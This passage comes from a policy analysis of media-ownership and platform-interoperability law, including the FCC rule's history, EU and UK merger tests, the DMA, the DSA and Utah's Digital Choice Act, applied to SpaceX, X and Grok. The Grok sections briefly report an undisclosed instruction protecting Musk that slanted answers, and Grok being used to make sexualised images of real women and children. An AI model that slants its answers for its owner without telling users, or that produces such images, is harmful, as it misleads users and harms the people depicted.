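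### The 1975 rule

The FCC had once encouraged newspapers to start stations because it had few other qualified applicants. By 1975 it had enough applicants and was running out of channels to give them. The new rule applied to any English-language paper published at least four days a week and any station whose signal covered the paper's home city. A newspaper owner could still buy a station somewhere else.

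The FCC found the studies of joint ownership conflicting and inconclusive about harm, and it found no pattern of abuse by existing owners. It adopted the rule anyway because it thought "even a small gain in diversity" was worth pursuing. It quoted the same passage from the 1945 Associated Press decision that Judge Greene later used to justify AT&T's publishing ban.

The FCC was more cautious about companies that already owned both. Making all of them sell would have disrupted local service, and the FCC did not think "a mere hoped-for gain in diversity" justified that. It ordered a sale only where one owner had a community's only daily newspaper and either its only broadcast station or its only television station. After two exemptions, the order applied to 16 combinations.

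Publishers and broadcasters sued, arguing that the rule violated their right to free speech and that the FCC had not shown it would produce more viewpoints. A campaign group and the Justice Department complained that the rule was too weak, and an appeals court told the FCC to break up most existing newspaper-broadcaster combinations too. In *Federal Communications Commission v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court restored the FCC's original rule without dissent.

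Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that the evidence was inconclusive. But he reasoned that specific abuses by joint owners are hard to document, and that nobody can measure diversity of viewpoint without judging the quality of what people publish, which governments should avoid. The FCC could therefore rely on its own experience, which suggested that a newspaper and a station would differ less in viewpoint under one owner than if rivals ran them. On free speech, Marshall pointed out that far more people wanted to broadcast than the airwaves could hold. Since the government had to choose among them, it could do so with the aim of spreading ownership.

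This precedent is only partly useful against SpaceX. It allowed a regulator to act before anyone had caught an owner abusing joint control, which would help with a company like X, which holds most of the evidence itself. But the FCC was much more willing to prevent new combinations than to split existing ones, and SpaceX's combination already exists. X and Grok also don't need broadcasting licences, so Marshall's argument about scarce airwaves doesn't apply to them.

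### The repeal

In its *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2016), the FCC loosened the rule but kept it, concluding that websites could not replace newspapers and broadcasters as sources of local news. Fifteen months later, under a new president, the commissioners voted three to two to repeal it. The FCC explained the repeal in a second order, also called the *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018).

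| Subject | Evidence for repeal | Evidence for keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stations | Since the late 1960s, full-power radio stations had grown from 6,197 to 15,512 and television stations from 851 to 1,775 | The growth was nationwide and may have missed some local markets |
| Where people get news | By 2016 only 20% of adults often got news from print newspapers, and 5% of those under 30 | Newspapers and local television may still have been the main sources of local news |
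| Amount of local news | Television stations that shared an owner with a newspaper aired more local news than others, by 7–10% in one study and 50% in another | All the stations in such a market together may have aired less, though this result was too imprecise to rely on |

The last row matters most to the public. If a joint owner's station airs more local news but its competitors cut back, people could get less news overall and have fewer independent sources. The FCC accepted that repeal might cause some loss of viewpoint diversity, but thought the internet had made that loss small. According to Oyez's *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the FCC did no new fact-finding before changing its mind.

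An appeals court blocked the repeal in 2019 for a different reason. It found that the FCC had used incompatible data to predict how the change would affect station ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), holding that an agency does not need perfect data or studies of its own. *Supreme Court Awards the FCC for Long Neglecting Its Mandate* (2021), from Free Press, an advocacy group that had helped bring the case, complained that the FCC kept loosening its limits without studying the results.

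The FCC could thus impose or drop the rule without proving what effect this would have. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, noted that the Court had declined to limit the FCC's power to consider viewpoint diversity in future. A later FCC could therefore try to restore the rule, but it would have to explain why the rule should single out print newspapers when so few people read them.

### Whether owners change the news

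Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns many American television stations and has a conservative reputation, bought 14 more in September 2017. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain used transcripts of weekday news programmes to compare the ten that produced their own news with other stations in the same markets, before and after the sale. At Sinclair's new stations, the share of airtime for national politics rose by about 3 percentage points, or a quarter of the usual level, which adds nearly a minute to a half-hour programme. The share for local politics fell by about 1.5 points, or half a minute.

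The newly acquired stations' coverage of national politics also moved to the right. Martin and McCrain measured this by comparing the stations' phrases with those of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. The shift was about as large as the typical difference between a local station and the average. A typical programme lost about 600 of its roughly 25,000 viewing households, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The new coverage did not attract more viewers, so Sinclair evidently was not just giving local viewers what they wanted.

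Politics may not have been Sinclair's only motive. A company can produce a national story once and show it on all its stations, while a story about a town council is useful in only one market. Sinclair's new stations also gave more time to scandals involving Trump, which an owner interested only in helping Republicans would probably have avoided.

Other owners behaved differently. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 purchases by the three largest station groups. Sinclair cut coverage of local events and politicians by about 10%, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no clear difference. Viewers hardly reacted. The purchases also had no measurable effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress, perhaps because most markets had several other stations that had not changed hands. The paper concludes that rules preserving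 competition within each market are still important.

By November 2000, cable companies had added Fox News in about a fifth of American towns. *The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, measured the channel's effect on votes by comparing how voting changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in 9,256 towns with and without it. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where Fox was available, in an election that George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes. The gain implies that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience.

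But Fox was a new channel with a new point of view, so its arrival also added to media plurality. The study is good evidence that a slanted outlet can influence voting, but not that joint ownership makes an outlet more persuasive.

In Italy, even entertainment television influenced votes. Silvio Berlusconi's television company, Mediaset, spread across the country in the early 1980s, showing mostly films, soap operas and game shows. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) compared towns that could receive it before 1985 with similar towns that got it later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about one percentage point better in the towns with early access, and the difference lasted for five elections. They suggest that people who grew up with this entertainment were less engaged in civic life and more open to his populist style. If so, a regulator using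 a measure that counts only news, such as Prat's attention share, would miss part of an owner's influence.

Some of the best evidence that audiences shape media slant more than owners do comes from newspapers. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) measured the slant of more than 400 American dailies by comparing their phrases with those used in Congress. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the differences between papers, and ownership explained far less. A chain that owned papers in a liberal city and a conservative one generally let each paper suit its readers.

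These findings are compatible with the Sinclair results. An owner seeking to maximise profit has good reason to tailor material to each audience, unless giving everyone the same material is much cheaper. An owner with political aims may accept a smaller audience, particularly if other people bear much of the cost, as SpaceX's other shareholders do. But owners' effects clearly vary, so a merger does not change viewpoints predictably.

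### How Europe and Britain review media mergers

Article 22 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) requires every member state to assess how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from their effect on competition. It has applied since August 2025. Regulators used Britain's older media public-interest test when Fox tried to buy Sky.

| | Article 22 | British test |
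|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A change of control involving a media company or a platform that gives access to media content, if it could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence | A minister's decision to intervene in a merger involving a newspaper, a broadcaster or, since 2025, an online news publisher or news magazine |
| Who decides | An authority chosen by each country, with the media regulator at least substantially involved | The culture secretary, after reports from the media regulator, Ofcom, and the competition authority |
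| What they can order | It depends on national law, but can include permanent conditions | A ban, conditions or the sale of a business |
| Social platforms | Included | Not included unless they publish news themselves |
| AI chatbots | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Article 22 requires authorities to consider a merger's effect on public opinion, the online environment and the parties' other businesses. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research centre in Florence, explains that outside business interests count against a merger because owners may use their influence over opinion to help their other companies. Prat illustrated this risk with the car manufacturer who owned a newspaper. The centre also wants the European Commission to make clear that other sources online do not by themselves guarantee pluralism. The FCC relied heavily on the existence of such sources when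 it repealed the American rule.

Authorities must also consider whether the companies could survive without the merger. They can approve a rescue on condition that the new owner permanently protects editorial independence. The Dutch competition authority took a similar approach under its existing powers when it allowed the newspaper publisher DPG to buy RTL's Dutch television business, with conditions to protect pluralism and editorial independence. The 1975 rule was designed to stop this kind of combination.

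Many governments have been slow to act on Article 22. In May 2026, only Croatia, Finland, Slovenia and Sweden had passed laws implementing it, and nine countries had no draft, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Implementation stage of Art. 22 of EMFA* (2026). A French court ruled that it could not force the government to implement the Act, and Luxembourg's bill gives its regulator no power to impose penalties. A company could therefore face a serious review in Finland and almost none in Romania.

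### Whether either test would have caught SpaceX

The table applies the current versions of both tests to the main steps that created today's SpaceX. It assumes that every EU country had fully implemented Article 22 by the date of each step.

| Step | Article 22 | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Musk buys Twitter, 2022 | Probably yes, because control of a large platform changed hands | No, because Twitter was not a news publisher |
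| Musk founds xAI, 2023 | No, because he did not buy a company | No, for the same reason |
| xAI buys X, 2025 | Probably not, because Musk already controlled both | No |
| SpaceX buys xAI, 2026 | Probably not, for the same reason | No |

Article 22 uses the definition of a merger in EU competition law, so it too would usually miss a transfer between companies that one person already controls. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom lists as a limit of the Act that it does not cover influence an owner builds up without a merger. Musk's purchase of Twitter would have been the best opportunity to apply Article 22, because authorities could at least have considered his ownership of Starlink then.

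If instead three unrelated companies owned Grok, X and Starlink today and wanted to merge, Article 22 would apply because X gives people access to news, even if regulators did not count Grok or Starlink as media businesses. A merger of Grok and Starlink alone would probably not be covered. EU law defines an online platform as a service that distributes users' material to the public, whereas a chatbot writes answers for one user at a time and a satellite network only carries data.

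The British test would not apply to any of these mergers, but it would if X bought a British newspaper. Ofcom could then look at how people come across that newspaper's stories on X. Ministers can create new grounds for intervention if Parliament agrees, as they did in 2008 to protect financial stability and in 2020 to help fight pandemics. They could add control of AI models or platforms in the same way, although Musk's existing control of all three businesses would still be an obstacle.

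### Officials who favour their friends

The main objection to all such reviews is that officials who judge a merger's effect on public opinion can use that power to help friendly owners. In 2010 Murdoch's News Corporation bid for the rest of BSkyB, as Sky was then called. The British minister responsible for deciding whether to allow the purchase told undercover reporters that he had "declared war" on Murdoch. The prime minister then gave the decision to Jeremy Hunt, who had already sent him a memo sympathetic to the bid. A public inquiry later found no credible evidence that Hunt was biased, but two ministers in a row had given people reason to doubt their impartiality.

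Hungary had a more serious case in 2018, when pro-government owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. Viktor Orbán's government declared the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review. Ordinarily, Hungary's competition authority must follow the opinion of a media council elected by parliament. A specialised regulator is therefore a weak safeguard if one party chooses all its members.

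American regulators can also bargain over content when they approve a change of ownership. Before the FCC let Skydance buy Paramount in July 2025, Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias at CBS. A company seeking approval has little reason to refuse such a request, and its owner may keep the regulator's preferences in mind long after the deal closes.

A fixed rule gives officials less room to favor owners for their politics. The 1975 rule applied to liberal and conservative newspapers alike, and Marshall relied on its indifference to what anyone published. He repeated an earlier warning that the case would be "wholly different" if the FCC chose licensees by their political views. But the FCC could grant exceptions, and these became political. In 1987 Congress barred the FCC from extending them, in wording that affected only Murdoch, who owned newspapers and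 television stations in New York and Boston. An appeals court struck down the provision the next year because it singled him out. A law written to apply only to Musk might fail for the same reason.

The European Act tries to limit favouritism through procedural rules. National rules must be objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory, with criteria and deadlines that companies can know in advance, according to *Media mergers* by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. If a merger could affect the wider European market, the national regulator must consult a board of its counterparts from other countries. It can reject the board's advice but must explain why. Ireland, where X has its European headquarters, plans to transfer these decisions from a minister to the regulator. In Britain a minister still decides, though Ofcom reports on the merger first and companies can challenge the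 decision in court.

A fixed rule for today's companies might bar anyone who owns a platform with more than 50 million users from owning a leading chatbot. Officials could enforce it without judging any posts or answers. But it would also separate Meta AI from Facebook and Gemini from YouTube, whether or not their owners had tried to influence anyone's politics.

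## European and Utah laws that make platforms connect to rivals

Laws that make platforms connect to rivals could let people leave a platform without losing their contacts, but so far they have done little to reduce Musk's power over X's users. The EU's main interoperability requirement applies to WhatsApp but not to X, and Utah's law protects only people in Utah. Neither affects Grok's answers to people who stay on X.

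### Why people stay on a platform they distrust

Suppose a user has 100 contacts on X and values each connection at $1 a month. A rival platform has a fairer feed, which the user values at $15 a month more than X's, but only 20 of the contacts have moved there. By leaving X, the user would lose $80 of connections and gain $15. If the two platforms exchanged posts and the user could still reach 90 of the 100 contacts, the loss would be only $10, and leaving would be worthwhile.

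People who leave a platform escape its owner's ranking system, and the fear of losing users gives the owner a reason not to slant the feed. That fear probably restrains Musk less than most owners, because the rest of SpaceX can cover X's losses. But interoperability could also help the people who stay. If Musk's critics could leave X and still reply to posts there, X's remaining users would keep seeing their corrections.

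### What platforms have to exchange

Two sets of technical rules, or protocols, already let separate social media services work together. Mastodon, a network of thousands of independently run servers, uses ActivityPub. When someone posts, their server sends a copy to every server where they have a follower, and replies come back the same way. Meta's Threads also uses ActivityPub for people who choose to share their posts with other services.

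Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, which separates storing posts from displaying them. Each user's posts sit in a repository on a server, other services collect posts from all the repositories, and apps show them to readers.

| | ActivityPub, as Mastodon uses it | AT Protocol, as Bluesky uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name tied to one server, like an email address | A permanent identifier that the user keeps when changing servers |
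| Contacts | Followers move too, if the old server cooperates | Followers stay attached to the identifier |
| Posts | Old posts stay on the old server | Posts can move with the account |
| Private messages | Servers pass them on, generally without end-to-end encryption | Bluesky launched them outside the protocol |
| Ranking | Each server or app decides | Users can choose feeds that outsiders run |

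The AT Protocol gives more protection against a hostile owner, because a user with a backup and a recovery key can move to another server even if the old server's operator refuses to help. But most Bluesky users keep their accounts on Bluesky's own servers, so the company still has a great deal of control over the network.

Open networks are harder to protect from spam and abuse. In February 2024 spammers created accounts on small, neglected Mastodon servers and used them to send spam across the rest of the network. When Gab, the right-wing social network, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many servers refused to connect to it. A law that required every service to accept every other service's posts would take away their ability to refuse.

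Contacts are also a privacy problem, because a list of one person's friends contains information about other people. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and it collected data on them and their friends, as many as 87 million Facebook users in all. A law can require each friend's consent, but then someone who switches platforms will lose touch with every friend who ignores the request.

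### Letting someone else rank the posts

Users might not need to leave a platform if they could choose who ranked their feed. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", outside services that would filter and order a platform's posts for users who chose them. A newspaper, a charity or a company could run one. The ACCESS Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, would have let users authorise an outside service to manage their accounts on the largest platforms, but Congress never passed it.

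Bluesky already works partly this way. When a user opens an outside feed, the app requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the feed's operator, then fetches and displays those posts. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension did something similar on X without the company's help.

Prat's index indicates roughly how many people would have to use such a service. In the earlier example, an electorate of heavy users gave X and Grok half its attention, so an owner of both could overturn any lead. Suppose some of these people now choose an outside ranking service, and X's owner has no influence over what it shows them.

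| Heavy users who choose outside ranking | Owner's attention share | Owner's power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| One in ten | 47.5% | 90% |
| Half | 37.5% | 60% |
| All | 25% | 33% |

One in ten people switching would be a good result for an optional setting, since most people keep the default. But it would barely reduce the owner's power, and the owner would still have Grok even if everybody switched.

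The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how platforms handle content, requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but it does not require them to allow outside ranking services. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggested that a choice of feed may come too late for people who have already used X's algorithm. Some people would no doubt choose a service that confirmed their political views, but different services would at least push people in different directions.

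### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. It requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to connect with smaller rivals that ask. WhatsApp has had to do this since March 2024 for texts, pictures and files sent between two people, and since 2025 for group chats. The requirement will extend to calls in 2027. The gatekeeper must keep messages as secure as before, including any end-to-end encryption.

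Meta announced the first connections to WhatsApp in November 2025, with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. European users have to opt in before they can exchange messages with people on those apps. Signal and Threema, two better-known competitors, had said they would not connect, citing privacy concerns. So the duty has created a working connection, but the rivals people would be most likely to switch to don't use it.

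Private chats have no ranking system for an owner to slant. A similar duty for social networks would do more to weaken an owner's control over the narrative, and the Act required the Commission to consider one by May 2026. Creating that duty would take new legislation.

That duty probably would not apply to X either, because X is not a gatekeeper. It had enough European users to meet the Act's size test, but the Commission decided in October 2024 that it was not an important route for businesses to reach customers. This is the same gap that Prat found in merger law, since a platform can matter a great deal to voters even if it matters very little to businesses.

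The EU's Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants, and the European Commission might decide that Grok is one. A service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify for regulation under the Act. Grok's features had 117 million monthly users worldwide in March 2026, so about 38% of them would have to be in the EU. Starlink is less likely to qualify because the Act mostly leaves telecommunications networks to other laws.

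For now, the Act is more likely to help Grok than to restrain it. Google must give other companies' products the same access to Android's features as its own, free of charge. In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify how this applies to AI assistants. If Gemini can answer a spoken command or act inside other apps, for example, Google might have to let Grok and ChatGPT do the same. Google must also share search data with rival search engines, and the Commission began to examine whether chatbot companies should get that data too.

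### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The clearest attempt by a platform owner to exclude rival AI models was on WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for business customers to bar companies whose main product was an AI assistant. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general chatbot on the service. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had been using ChatGPT there.

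In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and the Commission opened its own case. Both acted under ordinary competition law, which applies to dominant companies whether or not they are gatekeepers. Meta then offered to let its rivals back in for a fee.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while the investigation continued. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

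Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". It has a point about who benefits, since OpenAI is one of the beneficiaries and is not a struggling newcomer. Meta also argued that its rivals did not need WhatsApp and that chatbots put a technical strain on the service. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, which was published later.

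Meta's ban made Meta AI the easiest chatbot for WhatsApp users to consult, and a person who asks only one chatbot has nothing to compare its answers with. People can still install ChatGPT as a separate app, so the ban did not cut anyone off from other accounts of events.

A similar order might require X to give other chatbots a button as prominent as Grok's and the same access to live posts. People who wanted a post checked could then easily ask a model with a different owner. But competition authorities would first have to show that X was dominant, which would be difficult because Meta's and Google's platforms are so much larger.

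### Utah's Digital Choice Act

Utah has gone further than the EU by requiring interoperability for social media. Its House passed the law by 64 votes to 1, according to Harvard's Ash Center, and the governor signed it in March 2025. Project Liberty's *Why Utah’s Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* compared the result to email, which works across different providers. Project Liberty has a stake in the law because it has backed its own social networking protocol.

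The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users share their data, including posts, reactions and connections, with other services. Companies must do this through an open protocol that is free of patents and licence fees. With a user's permission, third parties must also be able to get the user's posts and be notified of new ones. Companies may charge a reasonable fee to those who make heavy use of the connection.

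The duty does not cover ranking systems or anything the company infers about a user. An outside service could therefore collect posts from users who had agreed and rank them in its own app, but it could not change the order of posts inside X.

In March 2026, state senator John D. Johnson proposed repealing the law before it took effect. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) instead kept the law and changed several of its duties, starting in July 2027.

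| | Since July 2026 | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "Synchronous" sharing | Continuous sharing in real time, with an allowance for temporary faults |
| Other people's replies to a user's posts | Part of the user's data, unless private | No longer part of it |
| Contacts | The law requires a user's consent to share that user's data | Each contact must also agree before somebody else's transfer includes their data |
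| A company's internal connections | Rivals must get an equivalent version | No such duty |
| Data from other services | No explicit rule | No duty to receive it |

The last change makes the comparison with email much weaker. If a critic of Musk moved from X to Bluesky, X would have to send Bluesky the critic's posts, and those of any contacts who agreed, but it would not have to show its own users anything the critic wrote on Bluesky. Email would be far less useful if providers had to send messages but not accept them. But the change also lets a service keep out spam and abuse, as Mastodon's servers did with Gab.

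The law also defines a user as someone located in Utah. If 20 of a person's 100 contacts lived there and half of those agreed to share their data, the person would keep 10 contacts after moving to a rival platform, compared with 90 in the earlier example. X could offer the same connection everywhere, but the law gives it no reason to.

Utah's law could in principle weaken data foreclosure as well, because a rival AI developer, as a third party, could ask X's users for their posts. Utah has about 1% of the American population. If one in ten of its X users agreed, the developer would get posts from about one in a thousand of X's American users. That would not be a substitute for the live stream that Grok uses.

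Utah's consumer protection division enforces the law within its existing budget. It can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, but nobody knows how courts would count violations. For refusing to connect, X could face a fine of up to $2,500, which it could ignore, if courts counted one violation, or up to $250 million if they counted one for each of 100,000 users.

No court is known to have ruled on whether the Digital Choice Act is constitutional. In 2024 NetChoice, whose members include X, persuaded a federal judge to block a different Utah law, which required platforms to check users' ages and limit some features for children, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Digital Choice Act may be easier to defend, because *Moody* protects a platform's choice of which posts to display and the Act does not make X display anything. X could still object to the cost and to the risk to its users'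 privacy.

### Opening X's data to researchers

Researchers could detect a slanted feed much more easily with a platform's data, and the Digital Services Act gives them a right to some of it. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualified researchers study public posts. Rules that the Commission published in July 2025 added access to platforms' internal data (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Act also requires these platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate.

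Internal data could help settle questions such as why Musk's view counts rose in July 2024. The research has to concern risks in the EU, so an American election would not qualify by itself. But a researcher could study whether X promoted Musk's posts supporting the far-right party AfD before Germany's election in February 2025.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue check marks misled users about who had been verified and that its advertising database was inadequate. A third of the fine, €40 million, was for obstructing researchers, as Bekavac and Palmieri explain in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026). X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could collect.

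The decision also set standards for other platforms. Platforms cannot use high prices to restrict research, reject people because of where they work or live, or write contracts that forbid automated collection of public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. X's terms had forbidden such collection, which outsiders have often used to study platforms that would not cooperate.

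In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising database and give researchers access, calling the measures an important step in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan.

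X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the decision. The fine, about $137 million, is small for SpaceX, which spent roughly that much on capital projects every 15 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The order to open X's data matters more for public knowledge than the fine does.

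### The Grok investigation

The Commission opened a second case in January 2026, after X users had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. It also widened an older investigation of X's recommendations to cover the platform's switch to a Grok-based ranking system.

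The Commission had not decided the Grok case by early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok, whether as part of X or as a related system. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to a count Vergnolle cites, at least 23,000 such images from Grok then circulated on X.

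The case is about illegal images, but if the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X will also have to assess Grok's effect on elections and public debate. It would have to consider the model and the feed together, which no other law in force clearly requires. The Commission could then challenge a weak assessment, though it would find it harder to prove that a political slant was a systemic risk than that an image was illegal. Grok's own website and app may fall outside the duty, because the Act's platform rules cover services that spread users' posts to the public.

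Joint ownership might make penalties under the Act more effective. The maximum fine is 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, so X could face a much larger fine than it could as a separate company if the Commission counted all of SpaceX's revenue. Starlink's bank accounts in Brazil similarly made it easier for a court there to collect X's fines.

### Switching between chatbots

People can already switch chatbots more easily than social networks, because their friends don't have to move with them. The main thing they lose is their history. A chatbot with a record of somebody's job, health and past questions can give more useful answers than one without it.

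European data protection law entitles people to a portable copy of the data they have provided. This should include their questions to a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it includes the answers. Several companies let users download both, and Anthropic has offered a tool that has users ask their old chatbot to write out its stored memory and then paste the result into Claude. When Meta's ban forced Microsoft's Copilot off WhatsApp, people who had used it there could not transfer their conversations to Microsoft's own app, because WhatsApp had not linked them to a Microsoft account.

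Imported chat history could carry over the old model's slant. If Grok told a user that a policy had failed and recorded this as background in its summary, the next chatbot might treat the claim as established, which would be another case of false confirmation. Transferring only the user's own questions and preferences would be safer but less useful.

Developers already have some interoperability between models. Many AI companies, including xAI, have designed their interfaces to work with software written for OpenAI's models, so a programmer can often switch supplier by changing a few lines of code. A news app's developer who distrusted Grok could therefore replace it quickly, but the app's readers could switch models only if the developer gave them that option.

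These laws would not have prevented the Grok incidents of 2025. Users who saw the instruction protecting Musk could have left, but xAI had not announced it, and people who don't know that an answer is slanted have little reason to switch.

### Satellite dishes that work on more than one network

A Starlink dish connects only to Starlink, so customers who switch networks have to buy new equipment. A law could require satellite companies to publish enough technical detail for manufacturers to build dishes that work on several networks. Starlink and OneWeb use similar frequencies for their customers, and the American military has tested terminals that can switch between commercial networks. Such a dish would still have to track each network's satellites and use its signals and security, which would probably make it more expensive.

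The EU's open-internet regulation gives customers a right to choose their own equipment. That might help somebody connect another company's dish to Starlink, but it does not oblige SpaceX to make its own dishes work with other satellite networks. Switching could be easier with mobile phones, because recent standards let ordinary phones connect directly to satellites. A phone company could in principle change satellite operators without its customers buying anything, although these connections are much slower than those through a dish.

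When Starlink imposed its speed limit in October 2026, a shared standard might have let Ukrainian drone crews switch to another network, but only if that network had room for them and its owner allowed fast-moving drones.
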